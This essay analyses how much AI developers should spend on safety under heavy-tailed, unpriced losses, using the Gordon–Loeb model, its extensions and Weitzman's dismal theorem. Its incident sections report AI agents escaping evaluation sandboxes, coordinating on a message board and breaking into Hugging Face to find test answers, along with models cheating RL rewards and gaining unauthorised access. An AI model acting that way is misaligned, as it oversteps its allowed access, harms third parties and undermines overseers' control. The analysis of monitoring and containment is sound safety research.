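# How much AI developers should spend on safety and security when losses are heavy-tailed and unpriced

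## What safety spending is and why its best level is disputed

Safety spending is everything an AI developer gives up to reduce the chance or size of harm from its systems. It includes money, computing power, skilled engineers' hours and calendar time, all of which are limited and could otherwise go toward a bigger model or an earlier release. Airlines and chemical plants face a similar choice, but AI developers have much less accident history to go on, and much of the damage from a bad accident could fall on people who never dealt with the company.

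### What the spending buys

Part of safety spending goes to testing. Developers run evaluations, sets of tasks that show what a model can do and how it behaves, to decide which safeguards it needs.

Alignment work tries to make the system behave as intended and respond to human oversight. Much of this is quality control. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts practice tasks and earns a reward for success. A badly built task can reward cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an idea of how much time this work can take. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training on one model after it saw signs of such cheating. In April, it froze all changes to its practice environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults,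 and returned the flagged ones to use only after repairing them.

Monitoring means watching what a model does, and any reasoning it writes out, while it runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company does this. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to automated investigators that use more computing power. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, the system pages staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, though the amount varies a lot between workloads.

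Security spending is the part of safety spending that protects models, weights and systems from theft, intrusion and misuse. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and a thief who copies them has the model. Anthropic has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and it has set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. Safety spending also covers incident response, which means finding out what went wrong, stopping it and telling those who were harmed. By October 2026 OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

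Safety spending is hard to add up because much of it is also ordinary good business. Securing the weights protects a trade secret, and fixing a broken practice task probably makes the model better as well as safer. Anyone estimating safety spending has to decide how much of this work to count as a sacrifice, and two honest accountants could reach very different totals.

What the spending achieves is harder still to measure, because nobody can observe the accidents it prevented. Anthropic tried to measure this by deliberately training a large model on 80 real practice environments that were open to cheating, then testing it in simulated scenarios, some of which drew on the incidents of that summer. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside systems. None of the publicly available Claude models that Anthropic ran through the same cybersecurity simulations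 misbehaved as badly. This is decent evidence that weeding out bad environments helps, though it comes from the company whose spending is in question. The experiment does not show how much a second month of the April freeze would have added, which a developer would need to know to set a budget.

### Delay and staff time as spending

The 2026 pauses are the clearest case of developers giving up development time for safety. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research environments and attacked them to find weak points. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer. The company wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a sum. It paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration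 error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI says its two-week pause in August "did not halt all research", and some work restarted early under stricter controls. The pause therefore cost the company the value of having the delayed runs' results two weeks sooner, plus any market position lost by releasing products later, rather than two weeks of its total output. Outsiders cannot see how large either loss was, and OpenAI itself may only be able to guess at the lost market position.

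Anthropic also paused some work after its own models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and shut down its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It had already made a larger commitment by reassigning staff. From early April, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

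The salaries of those 150 engineers presumably stayed about the same, but Anthropic gave up the features they would have built. Economists call this an opportunity cost, and a safety budget that lists only dollars would omit it.

Anthropic's own dates put the transfer about three months before the July disclosures, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions it next to the pauses, which can make it look like a reaction to the summer's incidents. A company that spends before a loss is acting on its estimate of how likely the loss is, whereas later spending is partly to repair damage and partly to answer critics, so it is weaker evidence of how the company weighs risks in normal times.

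Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took the August pause as a positive sign but argued that no fixed delay is the right one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars. That seems sensible, but it doesn't specify how much time is enough. Another week of delay nearly always adds a little assurance, so someone has to decide when further delay is no longer worth it. Economic models of safety spending are attempts to define that point.

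### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, another company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that other developers share. AI agents are models that carry out long series of actions without a person directing each one.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. To see their full ability, it left off safeguards that it applies to released products and relied on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without open internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found flaws in supporting software, reached the internet, shared what they had learned on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for solutions to the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it, and OpenAI (2026)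 acknowledged on 21 July that they were its own.

OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Staff fixed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reviewed a log of more than 17,000 events. They found no tampering with the public models and datasets. The disclosure does not say how much this work cost.

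OpenAI bore some of the cost. It helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face's defenders access to its models, and the August pause resulted partly from the break-in. It is unclear whether OpenAI will also pay for the harm. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked it for $100 million worth of computing power so that developers and researchers could build better defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed when Jacobs described the request in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. Delangue did not want to go to court. One reason, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian-language report of his CNN interview, is that a company of about 200 people has neither the means nor the wish for long litigation against the largest AI developers.

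Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in late September. The group wants a court order against further unauthorised access, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The suit seeks no damages and Hugging Face is not a party, so even a complete victory would leave Hugging Face to pay its own costs.

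The incident also shows how uneven safety spending can be within one company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report on the signals it had missed. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access by late May. The company already monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but it did not run the monitors on these evaluations. It now says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI also says that it improved the monitors using what it learned from the investigation. Still, if the 20% overhead holds for this kind of evaluation, monitoring them would have required only about a fifth more computing than the evaluations alone.

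The July break-in happened during a safety test. OpenAI was spending on evaluation but too little on containing the evaluation, so one kind of safety spending raised a risk that another kind should have lowered. Modeling safety spending as a single number means assuming that the developer divides the money sensibly among its uses, and the July break-in is a case where that assumption did not hold.

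### The terms of the calculation

*Expected loss* is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. A cyclist who each year has a 1-in-50 chance of losing a $500 bicycle and a 1-in-10 chance of losing a $50 lamp has an expected loss of $10 plus $5, or $15 a year. In the models, the benefit of safety spending is the reduction in expected loss.

*Marginal cost* is the cost of one more unit of something, and *marginal benefit* is the benefit that unit brings. The first $20 smoke alarm in a flat may save a life, while a ninth costs the same and adds almost nothing. Developers usually decide whether to add a particular measure, such as monitoring one more class of tests or holding a training run for one more week, rather than choosing between total safety and none. The relevant comparison is therefore between the measure's marginal cost and its marginal benefit.

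An *interior optimum* is a best level that lies strictly between nothing and the maximum. A hiker on a day hike does best with some water, but not with all the water she can lift. A *corner solution* is a best choice at an extreme, as when someone with a severe peanut allergy does best to eat no peanuts. For an AI developer, one corner is spending nothing on safety, and another is not building the system.

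Losses have a *heavy tail* when very large ones are rare but still account for most of the average loss. An insurer in a river valley can pay out more after one flood than it did in the thirty dry years before it. The cyclist's losses have no heavy tail, because a thief can take no more than the bicycle. OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot", which suggests it thinks much larger losses are possible.

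An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision. When someone practises the drums at midnight, the neighbours' lost sleep is an externality. So was the cost of Hugging Face's clean-up, since Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

An *unpriced risk* is one whose cost does not reach the developer through damages, insurance premiums, the cost of capital or customers' choices. A landlord's bad wiring is an unpriced risk to his tenants' lives if they cannot sue, no insurer or bank asks about the wiring, and prospective tenants cannot see it. An externality can be priced. If a court made a drummer pay his neighbours for every night he kept them awake, he would have a reason to buy practice pads.

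### Three questions

A middle level of safety spending may be best, as it is with ordinary precautions such as smoke alarms, where people buy one rather than nine. But some AI systems might be so harmless that extra precautions waste money, or so dangerous that no affordable precaution makes them worth building.

Heavy tails can make this calculation unreliable. Expected loss is an average, and a developer can estimate it from experience only if that experience includes the events that dominate the average. A few years of moderate incidents may be little help in estimating the losses that contribute most to it.

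A developer could calculate correctly and still spend too little on safety if it leaves out the losses its accidents cause everyone else. This raises the question of who would make it count them.

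## The expected-loss model and when a middle level of spending is best

A developer pays for precautions, and it also pays for the accidents that happen anyway. The standard economic model adds the two bills together and looks for the spending that makes the total smallest. Call the spending z, the probability of a loss after that spending S(z), and the size of the loss L. The developer chooses z to minimise

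z + S(z)·L

The second term is the expected loss that remains. Spending more raises the first term and lowers the second, so the best level of spending depends on how fast S falls as spending rises.

### Where the next dollar stops paying

Suppose the developer has spent z and is considering one more dollar. That dollar reduces expected loss by −S′(z)·L, where S′(z) is the slope of S, or the change in probability per extra dollar. (Spending lowers the probability, so the slope is negative and the minus sign makes the benefit positive.) If the reduction is worth more than a dollar, the developer should go ahead. If it is worth less, the developer has already spent too much. At the best level the two match:

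−S′(z)·L = 1

Economists call this the first-order condition. It means that the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Meeting this condition guarantees the lowest total cost when each dollar prevents less loss than the one before it, as with the smoke alarms. If even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, the best z is zero.

Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance each year of an accident costing it $4 billion, for an expected loss of $400 million a year. Suppose also that spending z million dollars a year lowers this to 400/(1 + 0.01z) million. The first $100 million halves the expected loss, and halving it again takes another $200 million.

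| Spending ($ million) | Expected loss left ($ million) | Total cost ($ million) | Loss prevented by the next $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | $4.00 |
| 50 | 267 | 317 | $1.78 |
| 100 | 200 | 300 | $1.00 |
| 200 | 133 | 333 | $0.44 |
| 300 | 100 | 400 | $0.25 |

The next dollar of spending prevents 4/(1 + 0.01z)² dollars of expected loss, which equals one dollar when z is 100. The best level of spending is therefore $100 million, which leaves an expected loss of $200 million and a total cost of $300 million. Spending $300 million would cut the expected loss to $100 million, but the total cost would be $400 million, the same as if the developer had spent nothing.

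Spending $80 million or $125 million instead of the best level, $100 million, raises the total cost by less than 1%. Misjudging the expected loss can raise it much more. If the expected loss without spending is E million, the best z is 10√E − 100 when E is above 100, and zero otherwise. A developer that wrongly believed its expected loss was $100 million would therefore spend nothing and bear a total cost of $400 million instead of $300 million.

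### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002) worked out this calculation for computer security in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They modeled how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. The firm makes one decision, in one period, about one threat. It is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome and would be equally happy with a sure $50 or a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing.

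The firm cannot change how likely an attack is, only how likely an attack is to succeed. Gordon and Loeb multiply the damage from a breach by the probability of an attack and call the product L. They call the chance that an attack succeeds without further spending the vulnerability, v, so the expected loss before spending is vL. The breach function S(z, v) gives the chance of success after the firm spends z. It has to meet three requirements:

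- If v is zero, S stays at zero whatever the firm spends.
- If the firm spends nothing, S equals v.
- Otherwise S always falls as spending rises, each dollar achieves less than the last, and enough money brings S as close to zero as the firm likes.

Gordon and Loeb worked through two suitable functions. The first is S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive the spending is. The $400 million example uses this function, with β equal to 1 and α equal to 0.01 per million dollars. The second is S = v^(αz + 1), which makes very vulnerable assets expensive to protect. Spending enough to double the exponent cuts a vulnerability of 0.5 to 0.25, but cuts one of 0.99 only to 0.98. With α at 0.00001 and L at $400,000, spending was worthwhile only for vulnerabilities between about 0.1 and 0.7, because there was too little risk to reduce below that range and reducing it cost too much above.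 Similarly, a developer whose model weights are already circulating online would protect very little by guarding its own copy better.

For both functions, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. This result became known as the 37% rule. The best share is often much lower. When β is 1, it is at most 25%, as in the $400 million example. A developer with four times the expected loss, $1.6 billion, would spend $300 million, or just under 19%.

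People also use the rule outside economics. In an interview with the University of Maryland's Smith Brain Trust (2022), Gordon said that the US Better Business Bureau had recommended the model to small businesses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the rule to organisations' controls on AI agents, and advises spending no more than a third of the expected harm on them.

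### Why the limit holds, and when it fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit applied to every breach function that met their requirements. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that it holds whenever S never rises with spending and is log-convex in spending, meaning that the logarithm of S is convex. For a falling S, this means each extra dollar removes at most as large a fraction of the remaining risk as the dollar before it.

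For the proof, let E be the expected loss before any spending, z* the best level of spending, and R the expected loss that remains at z*.

1. By the first-order condition, the last dollar removes one dollar of expected loss, which is a fraction 1/R of what remains.
2. By log-convexity, every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction.
3. Working back from z* to zero, the expected loss must therefore grow at least exponentially at the rate 1/R, so E is at least R·e^(z*/R).
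4. Rearranging, z*/E is at most (z*/R)·e^(−z*/R). An expression of the form x·e^(−x) is never larger than 1/e, whatever the value of x.

The best level of spending reaches the limit only if each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining expected loss and the spending equals the expected loss that remains afterward. If the expected loss is $400 million before any spending, both amounts would be about $147 million.

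Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, note that both of Gordon and Loeb's functions are log-convex and that Baryshnikov proved the same result independently. Lelarge also gives a practical reason to expect this shape. If a firm can choose among independent protections, each of which stops a certain fraction of the attacks that reach it, and buys the best value first, then each later purchase brings a smaller proportional gain. S is then log-convex, at least if the firm can buy protections in part. The weak point of this argument is the assumption of independence. If one software flaw lets an intruder past both the access controls and the monitoring, the second layer adds much less than its own test results would suggest.

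Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, had already shown that the limit can fail. He considered threats that a fixed sum of money can remove completely. Suppose $400 million removes the threat, and spending z million dollars, up to that amount, leaves an expected loss of 400(1 − z/400)² million dollars. The first-order condition gives a best z of 200, which leaves an expected loss of $100 million. Spending and expected loss total $300 million, as in the main example, but the developer spends half of its original expected loss instead of a quarter.

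Spending goes higher here because each dollar removes a larger proportion of the remaining risk as the developer approaches complete protection, and the last few dollars remove all of it. Willemson showed that functions of this kind can push the best share as close to 50% as one likes while meeting all of Gordon and Loeb's requirements. Without the requirement that the second derivative of S be continuous, the share could approach 100%. Kjell Hausken had broken the limit earlier, though Willemson points out that he departed further from the original assumptions, for example by using S-shaped functions. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to the model, accepts that the 37% rule can fail when Lelarge's assumptions do not hold.

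Fixed costs, which Gordon and Loeb assumed to be zero, can also push the best level of spending above the limit. In the $400 million example, the best spending saves the developer a net $100 million. If the developer first had to pay $90 million for a secure data centre, the project would still be worthwhile, and total spending would be $190 million, or 47.5% of the expected loss. If the data centre cost $110 million, the developer would do best to spend nothing.

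*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that a programme spending more than a third of expected harm is "over-insuring". That is too strong, because the excess might reflect fixed costs or a threat that the organisation can eliminate outright, rather than waste. Gordon and Loeb's z also counts only spending beyond the protection a firm already has, so a developer that compared its entire safety budget with the 37% figure would be misapplying the rule, even if it knew its expected loss.

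### When the first dollar does not pay

In the main example, spending is zero when the expected loss is $100 million or less. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, finds the same kind of threshold in a model of a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend defending it.

The breach probability in Choi's model is deployment divided by the sum of deployment and defence. It equals one when there is no defence, meaning that the extra risk from AI, as distinct from the risk from the firm's other systems, is fully exposed. It falls to one half when defence equals deployment. The damage from a breach is deployment × λ × θ, where θ is the capability of the AI system and λ measures how much harm an intruder could do given the firm's access controls and containment.

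The first unit of defence prevents λθ units of expected loss. If λθ is 1 or less, that unit prevents no more loss than it costs, so the best defence is zero. If λθ is above 1, the firm should buy √(λθ) − 1 units of defence for each unit of AI it deploys. In the $400 million example, deployment is 100 and λθ is 4, so the best defence is 100 × (2 − 1) = 100. The amount of AI the firm deploys affects how large its security budget should be, but not whether it should have one.

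Choi's main result is what he calls the deployment paradox, in which a better AI system leads a firm to use less AI. Once defence is worthwhile, each unit of deployment has a defence cost of √(λθ) − 1 and a remaining expected loss of √(λθ). A small increase in θ raises the productivity of each unit by the same amount, but raises the sum of these two costs by √(λ/θ) times that amount. If θ is below λ, the costs rise more than productivity does, and the firm does better to deploy less.

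Choi set λ for several industries in proportion to their average data-breach costs. For healthcare, where λ is 2, the best deployment falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then rises to 1.68 at a capability of 5. For retail, where λ is 0.71, it rises throughout, from 2.15 to 4.23. A financial services firm would turn down an upgrade in capability from 0.5 to 2 because its value would fall from 1.76 to 1.69. Choi presents these numbers as illustrations of the model, not estimates of what firms do.

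The model also allows the opposite extreme, where the firm deploys no AI. This happens over a range of capabilities if λ exceeds μ + 1, where μ measures how ready the organisation is to use AI productively. In that range, AI costs more than it brings in, even with the best defence the firm can afford.

The paradox depends on the assumption that firms give more capable systems more access and authority. This seems plausible for agents, which are useful largely because they can reach data and act on it. But Choi acknowledges that no dataset records how much authority firms give systems of different capability, so nobody has tested the assumption at scale. A firm that restricted each system to what its task required would weaken the link between capability and damage. A better system would again lead to more deployment if that link were gone.

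### When enough defence makes the attacker stop

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the attacker keeps attacking however well the firm defends itself, but real attackers can give up. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) let the attacker respond to the defense in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. The defender first commits to how much it will spend on finding its own vulnerabilities and on repairing the system after a break-in. The attacker sees that commitment before deciding how hard to search for a way in, which makes this a Stackelberg game.

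Finding vulnerabilities sooner lowers the attacker's chance of getting in, and repairing faster shortens the time in which a break-in is useful. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the attacker stops searching once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate reaches a threshold. The threshold is higher when a successful attack is worth more or the attacker's search is more productive, and lower when the search costs more. Beyond the threshold, further defence has no benefit in the model because the expected loss is already zero.

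Whether the defender should go that far depends on the price. In their illustrative numbers, the defender has an expected loss of 4 if it adds nothing, and it needs 3 more units of discovery capacity to deter the attacker. Hold the repair rate fixed and vary the price of a unit:

- At a price of 2 or more, the defender buys nothing and accepts the risk.
- Between 1 and 2, it buys some capacity but the attacks continue. At 1.5, for instance, full deterrence would cost 4.5, more than the loss it prevents, so the defender buys about 0.8 units and leaves a one-in-three chance of a break-in.
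- At a price of 1 or less, it buys all 3 units and the attacks stop.

At a price of exactly 1, the defender spends 3 to avoid an expected loss of 4. That is 75% of the loss, about twice the supposed 37% ceiling. As in Willemson's example, spending exceeds the ceiling because a finite sum removes the whole loss and the final dollars are unusually valuable.

Attackers who respond to defences can also raise the best level of spending even if they aren't deterred. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers invest in wearing down the defences, and the defender's best spending is higher than in the Gordon–Loeb model. Cheap attacks also change what the defender spends money on. When Majumdar and Chavan made attacks very cheap, their defender put all its extra money into faster repair and none into discovery. If AI tools lower the cost of hacking, developers may therefore have good reason to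 move money from prevention to quick recovery.

Deterrence works only on attackers who weigh the gains from an attack against the effort and risk. Many criminals do this, but an accident has no attacker to deter, and it is unclear whether the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have responded to a higher chance of getting caught. For losses from accidents or from attackers that may not respond to deterrence, a developer should not count on the expected loss dropping to zero at some convenient level of spending.

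### When half a safeguard is worth little

The models so far mostly assume diminishing returns, in which the first dollars achieve the most. But some safeguards do little until they are nearly complete, just as a fence around half a field keeps in very few sheep. Monitoring can be similar, since trouble can start in the runs that nobody watches, as it did at OpenAI in July.

In a modified version of the example, spending z million dollars lowers the expected loss from E million to E/(1 + (z/100)²) million. The first $100 million still halves the loss, but the first few million barely reduce it. If E is 400, spending $10 million lowers the expected loss by only about $4 million, so the developer is worse off than if it spent nothing. The best choice is to spend about $161 million, or 40% of the original expected loss.

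The bigger change comes at smaller expected losses. If E is below $200 million, the best spending is zero. At exactly $200 million, spending nothing and spending $100 million both give a total cost of $200 million. As E increases beyond that, the best spending rises from $100 million. An amount strictly between zero and $100 million is never the best choice.

The usual advice to keep spending while the next dollar pays for itself fails here. A developer starting from zero would see the first few million achieve almost nothing and stop, even with an expected loss of $400 million. The developer has to compare funding the whole programme with funding none of it. Compromise budgets are also risky for this reason. Two managers who disagree about whether the expected loss is $150 million or $250 million might settle on spending $50 million, which is a poor choice whichever of them is right.

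It is hard to know in advance which safeguards have this shape. A developer could find out by measuring a safeguard's effect at several levels of spending, but it can rarely do this for serious accidents. Access controls on model weights probably have this shape to some degree, because a thief needs only one open route. Evaluations seem closer to the ordinary case, since a developer can test for the most worrying abilities first.

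### What the model assumes

The calculation needs S, which nobody has measured for an AI developer. Gordon and Loeb admitted that there was no simple procedure for estimating the probabilities in their model, and Willemson saw no reason to think their two functions matched any real case. The $400 million example has the same weakness, so its $100 million answer shows how the calculation works but is not a recommendation to any company.

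Spending in the model also changes only the probability of a loss. In practice, some spending makes the loss smaller, as when incident responders replace stolen credentials before anyone can use them. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton 2016) extends the Gordon–Loeb model so that spending can reduce both the probability and the size of a loss. A developer can mostly account for this by treating the expected loss, S·L, as a single quantity that falls with z, as the example already does.

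The basic model also leaves out timing. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models attacks that each make further attacks more likely for a while. In the paper's numerical results, a firm that adjusts its spending as attacks arrive does considerably better than one with a fixed plan. This gives developers a decent reason to spend heavily just after an incident, beyond repairing the damage or answering critics.

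More fundamentally, the first-order condition, −S′(z)·L = 1, also assumes that L is known and finite and that the firm cares only about its average loss. Gordon and Loeb wrote that they did not intend the model for cases "where a loss could be catastrophic", partly because a firm facing ruin would no longer care only about averages. If losses have a heavy tail, the developer may be unable to estimate L well enough to use the condition.

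The model also has a single developer, so a dollar of safety spending costs one dollar. A developer with rivals may also lose market position from a month's delay, which raises the right-hand side of the condition above one. Finally, the model assumes the developer bears the whole loss. If other people bear part of it, the developer will put a smaller L into the condition and choose a smaller z.

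## What heavy tails do to the calculation

The $400 million expected loss in the running example comes from a 10% yearly chance of an accident that costs exactly $4 billion. Real accidents vary in size. Suppose the chance stays at 10% and the average cost at $4 billion, but some accidents cost far more than others. If spending reduces the chance of accidents of every size by the same proportion, the best level of spending for a risk-neutral developer is still $100 million. But the developer may have no good way to find out the average cost, and different kinds of safety spending now have very different values.

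### The Pareto distribution

Economists usually describe heavy-tailed losses with the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is m, the probability that a loss X exceeds some larger amount x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

Here α is the tail index, which has nothing to do with the α in Gordon and Loeb's breach functions. When α is 3, a loss twice as large is eight times as rare. When α is 1, it is only twice as rare. For α above 1, the mean loss is

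αm/(α − 1)

The mean loss is infinite when α is 1 or below. We can see why by dividing the losses into bands, from m to 2m, from 2m to 4m, and so on. When α is 1, each band is half as likely as the one before but its losses are twice as big, so every band adds the same amount to the mean, and the bands never end. When α is below 1, each band adds more than the last. When α is above 1, each band adds less, so the sum is finite, but at an α of 1.2 each band still adds 87% as much as the one before it.

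Financial losses are finite, since no accident can cost more than everything people own. Chen and Wang (2024) accept this in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, but they defend infinite-mean models because these often fit real losses better than the alternatives. They also point out that infinite means arise in ordinary ways. For example, dividing 1 by a random number between 0 and 1 produces results with an infinite mean. Although each result is finite, the average of a long series of them never settles on a fixed value.

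Losses become very concentrated well before α reaches 1. The worst fraction q of events carries q^(1 − 1/α) of the expected loss, so the worst 1% carry 0.01^(1 − 1/α). Here are three versions of the running example, all with the same $4 billion mean:

| Tail index α | Smallest accident | Median accident | Worst 1% of accidents exceed | Share of expected loss from the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
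| 3 | $2.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $12 billion | 5% |
| 1.2 | $0.67 billion | $1.2 billion | $31 billion | 46% |
| 1.05 | $0.19 billion | $0.37 billion | $15 billion | 80% |

In the last row, a typical accident costs less than a tenth of the average one.

### What a record of past accidents misses

Suppose α is 1.2 and a developer has the costs of 20 past accidents. There is an 82% chance (0.99^20) that none of them belongs to the worst 1%. Such records average about $2.2 billion per accident, a little over half the true mean. Most of the other records contain a disaster big enough to push their average above the true mean, sometimes far above it. Across all possible records the average is correct, but the average of any one record is usually too low and occasionally much too high.

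A developer that trusted the $2.2 billion figure would estimate its expected loss at $217 million and spend $47 million on safety instead of $100 million. This mistake would raise its total cost only slightly, from $300 million to about $319 million. The mistake is much worse when α is 1.05. A record with none of the worst accidents then averages about $0.8 billion, so the developer would estimate its expected loss at $80 million and spend nothing on safety, which would raise its total cost by a third.

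More data would help, but slowly. At one accident every ten years, a single developer would need two centuries to collect 20.

The other way to fill in the tail is to assume something about it, usually a cap on the size of a loss. In the table, the smallest accident still costs $667 million, the yearly chance of an accident is still 10%, and any loss above the cap counts as equal to the cap.

| Assumed ceiling | Best spending if α = 1.2 ($ million) | Best spending if α = 0.7 ($ million) |
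|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 44 | 86 |
| $100 billion | 67 | 190 |
| $1 trillion | 80 | 329 |
| $10 trillion | 87 | 518 |
| None | 100 | No finite answer |

At an α of 1.2, the ceiling affects the budget, but the budget levels off as the ceiling rises. At 0.7, it keeps growing, because each tenfold increase in the ceiling roughly doubles the expected loss. The choice of ceiling then largely determines the budget, and someone who enters $100 billion because it looks suitably large may not realize this.

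### Fewer accidents or smaller ones

When losses are heavy-tailed, the number of accidents a safety programme prevents is a poor guide to its value, because accidents differ so much in size that preventing one can be worth far more than preventing another.

With α = 1.2, three programmes that each prevent one accident in ten can save very different amounts. Each lowers the yearly chance of an accident from 10% to 9%, so all three would look identical on a chart of incidents. Better quality control might remove a tenth of accidents regardless of size, which would save $40 million a year in expected loss. A programme that catches only the smallest tenth saves $7 million, and strong containment that stops only the largest tenth saves $273 million. If each costs $30 million a year, the second programme costs more than it saves, and the third saves about nine times its cost.

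Spending can be worth a lot if it limits how much accidents cost, even if it prevents none of them. Suppose fast shutdown and good isolation could keep any accident from costing more than $31 billion. The developer's expected loss would fall by $155 million with no change in the number of accidents.

Heavy tails also limit how much a developer gains by fixing whatever went wrong last time. The faults it finds and repairs this way are mostly those that cause the common, smaller accidents. Even if it eliminated the smallest 95% of accidents, 61% of the expected loss would remain. It would then have an accident only about once every 200 years, so it would probably think it had solved the problem.

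The fixes may still reduce tail risk, because small and large accidents can share a cause. A missing monitor, for example, might allow a harmless probe one month and a break-in the next. But a falling incident count is no evidence of that link, so a developer has to establish it in another way, such as by testing its containment against simulated severe cases.

### The dismal theorem

So far the question has been whether the mean loss in dollars is finite and knowable. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued that cost-benefit analysis can break down even when large losses look extremely improbable. He called his result the dismal theorem. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, took warming as his main case, but the mathematics is general and he listed "runaway computer systems" among the other catastrophes it might cover.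 The argument goes like this:

1. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's. Weitzman assumed constant relative risk aversion, a standard form of utility in which an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η). If η is 2, halving consumption makes the next unit four times as valuable. As C approaches zero, that value rises without limit.
2. Let Y be the logarithm of C, so that a collapse means a very negative Y. If Y follows a normal (bell-curve) distribution whose spread is known, terrible collapses are so improbable that the expected value of an extra future unit is finite.
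3. Nobody knows the spread. People must infer it from n observations and from prior knowledge, whose strength Weitzman represents by a number k. Averaging over all the spreads that might be true turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, whose tail falls off as a power of Y, much like a Pareto tail.
4. Far out in that tail, the probability of a collapse shrinks as a power of its size while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. The exponential growth wins, so the expected value of the extra unit is infinite. This holds for any finite amount of data.
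5. To get a finite answer, Weitzman put a floor under consumption. He tied the floor to a number, V here, for how much consumption people would give up per unit of reduction in the probability of catastrophe. The theorem is that, for any given n and k, the expected value of an extra unit grows without limit as V grows.

The heavy tail in step 3 comes from ignorance about the spread, so a careful statistician would have to reason with a heavy-tailed distribution even if the true distribution were thin-tailed.

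The result then depends heavily on V. Weitzman noted that estimates for an individual life are around 100 times yearly consumption, and that the figure for civilisation is presumably far higher. In his example, where V is 1,000, η is 2 and the chance of a catastrophe that ends all life is 0.5%, people would give up about 83% of consumption to avoid it. That share is qV/(1 + qV), where q is the probability of the catastrophe, so it falls to 33% if V is 100 and rises to 98% if V is 10,000. It is hard to see what evidence could settle which V is right.

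### The replies to Weitzman

William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, was the theorem's most prominent critic. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and does not apply to many uncertain situations. He developed the criticism in a discussion draft a year later.

One complaint concerns the utility function. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagines an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should pay the $10 trillion however small the chance of impact, even at 1 in 10^1,000,000. Societies accept tiny risks when removing them is ruinously expensive, and it seems right that they do. This objection works against the infinite result in step 4, but less well against step 5, where Weitzman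 had already made the worst outcome finitely bad.

Nordhaus also showed that a heavy tail alone does not make the expected value of an extra unit of consumption infinite. In his simplified version, where consumption has a Pareto-type tail, this happens only if η is greater than one plus the tail index. He estimated the index from economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got 4.2 for all declines above his cutoff and about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. With 3 as a representative value, η would have to be greater than 4, which he thought too high.

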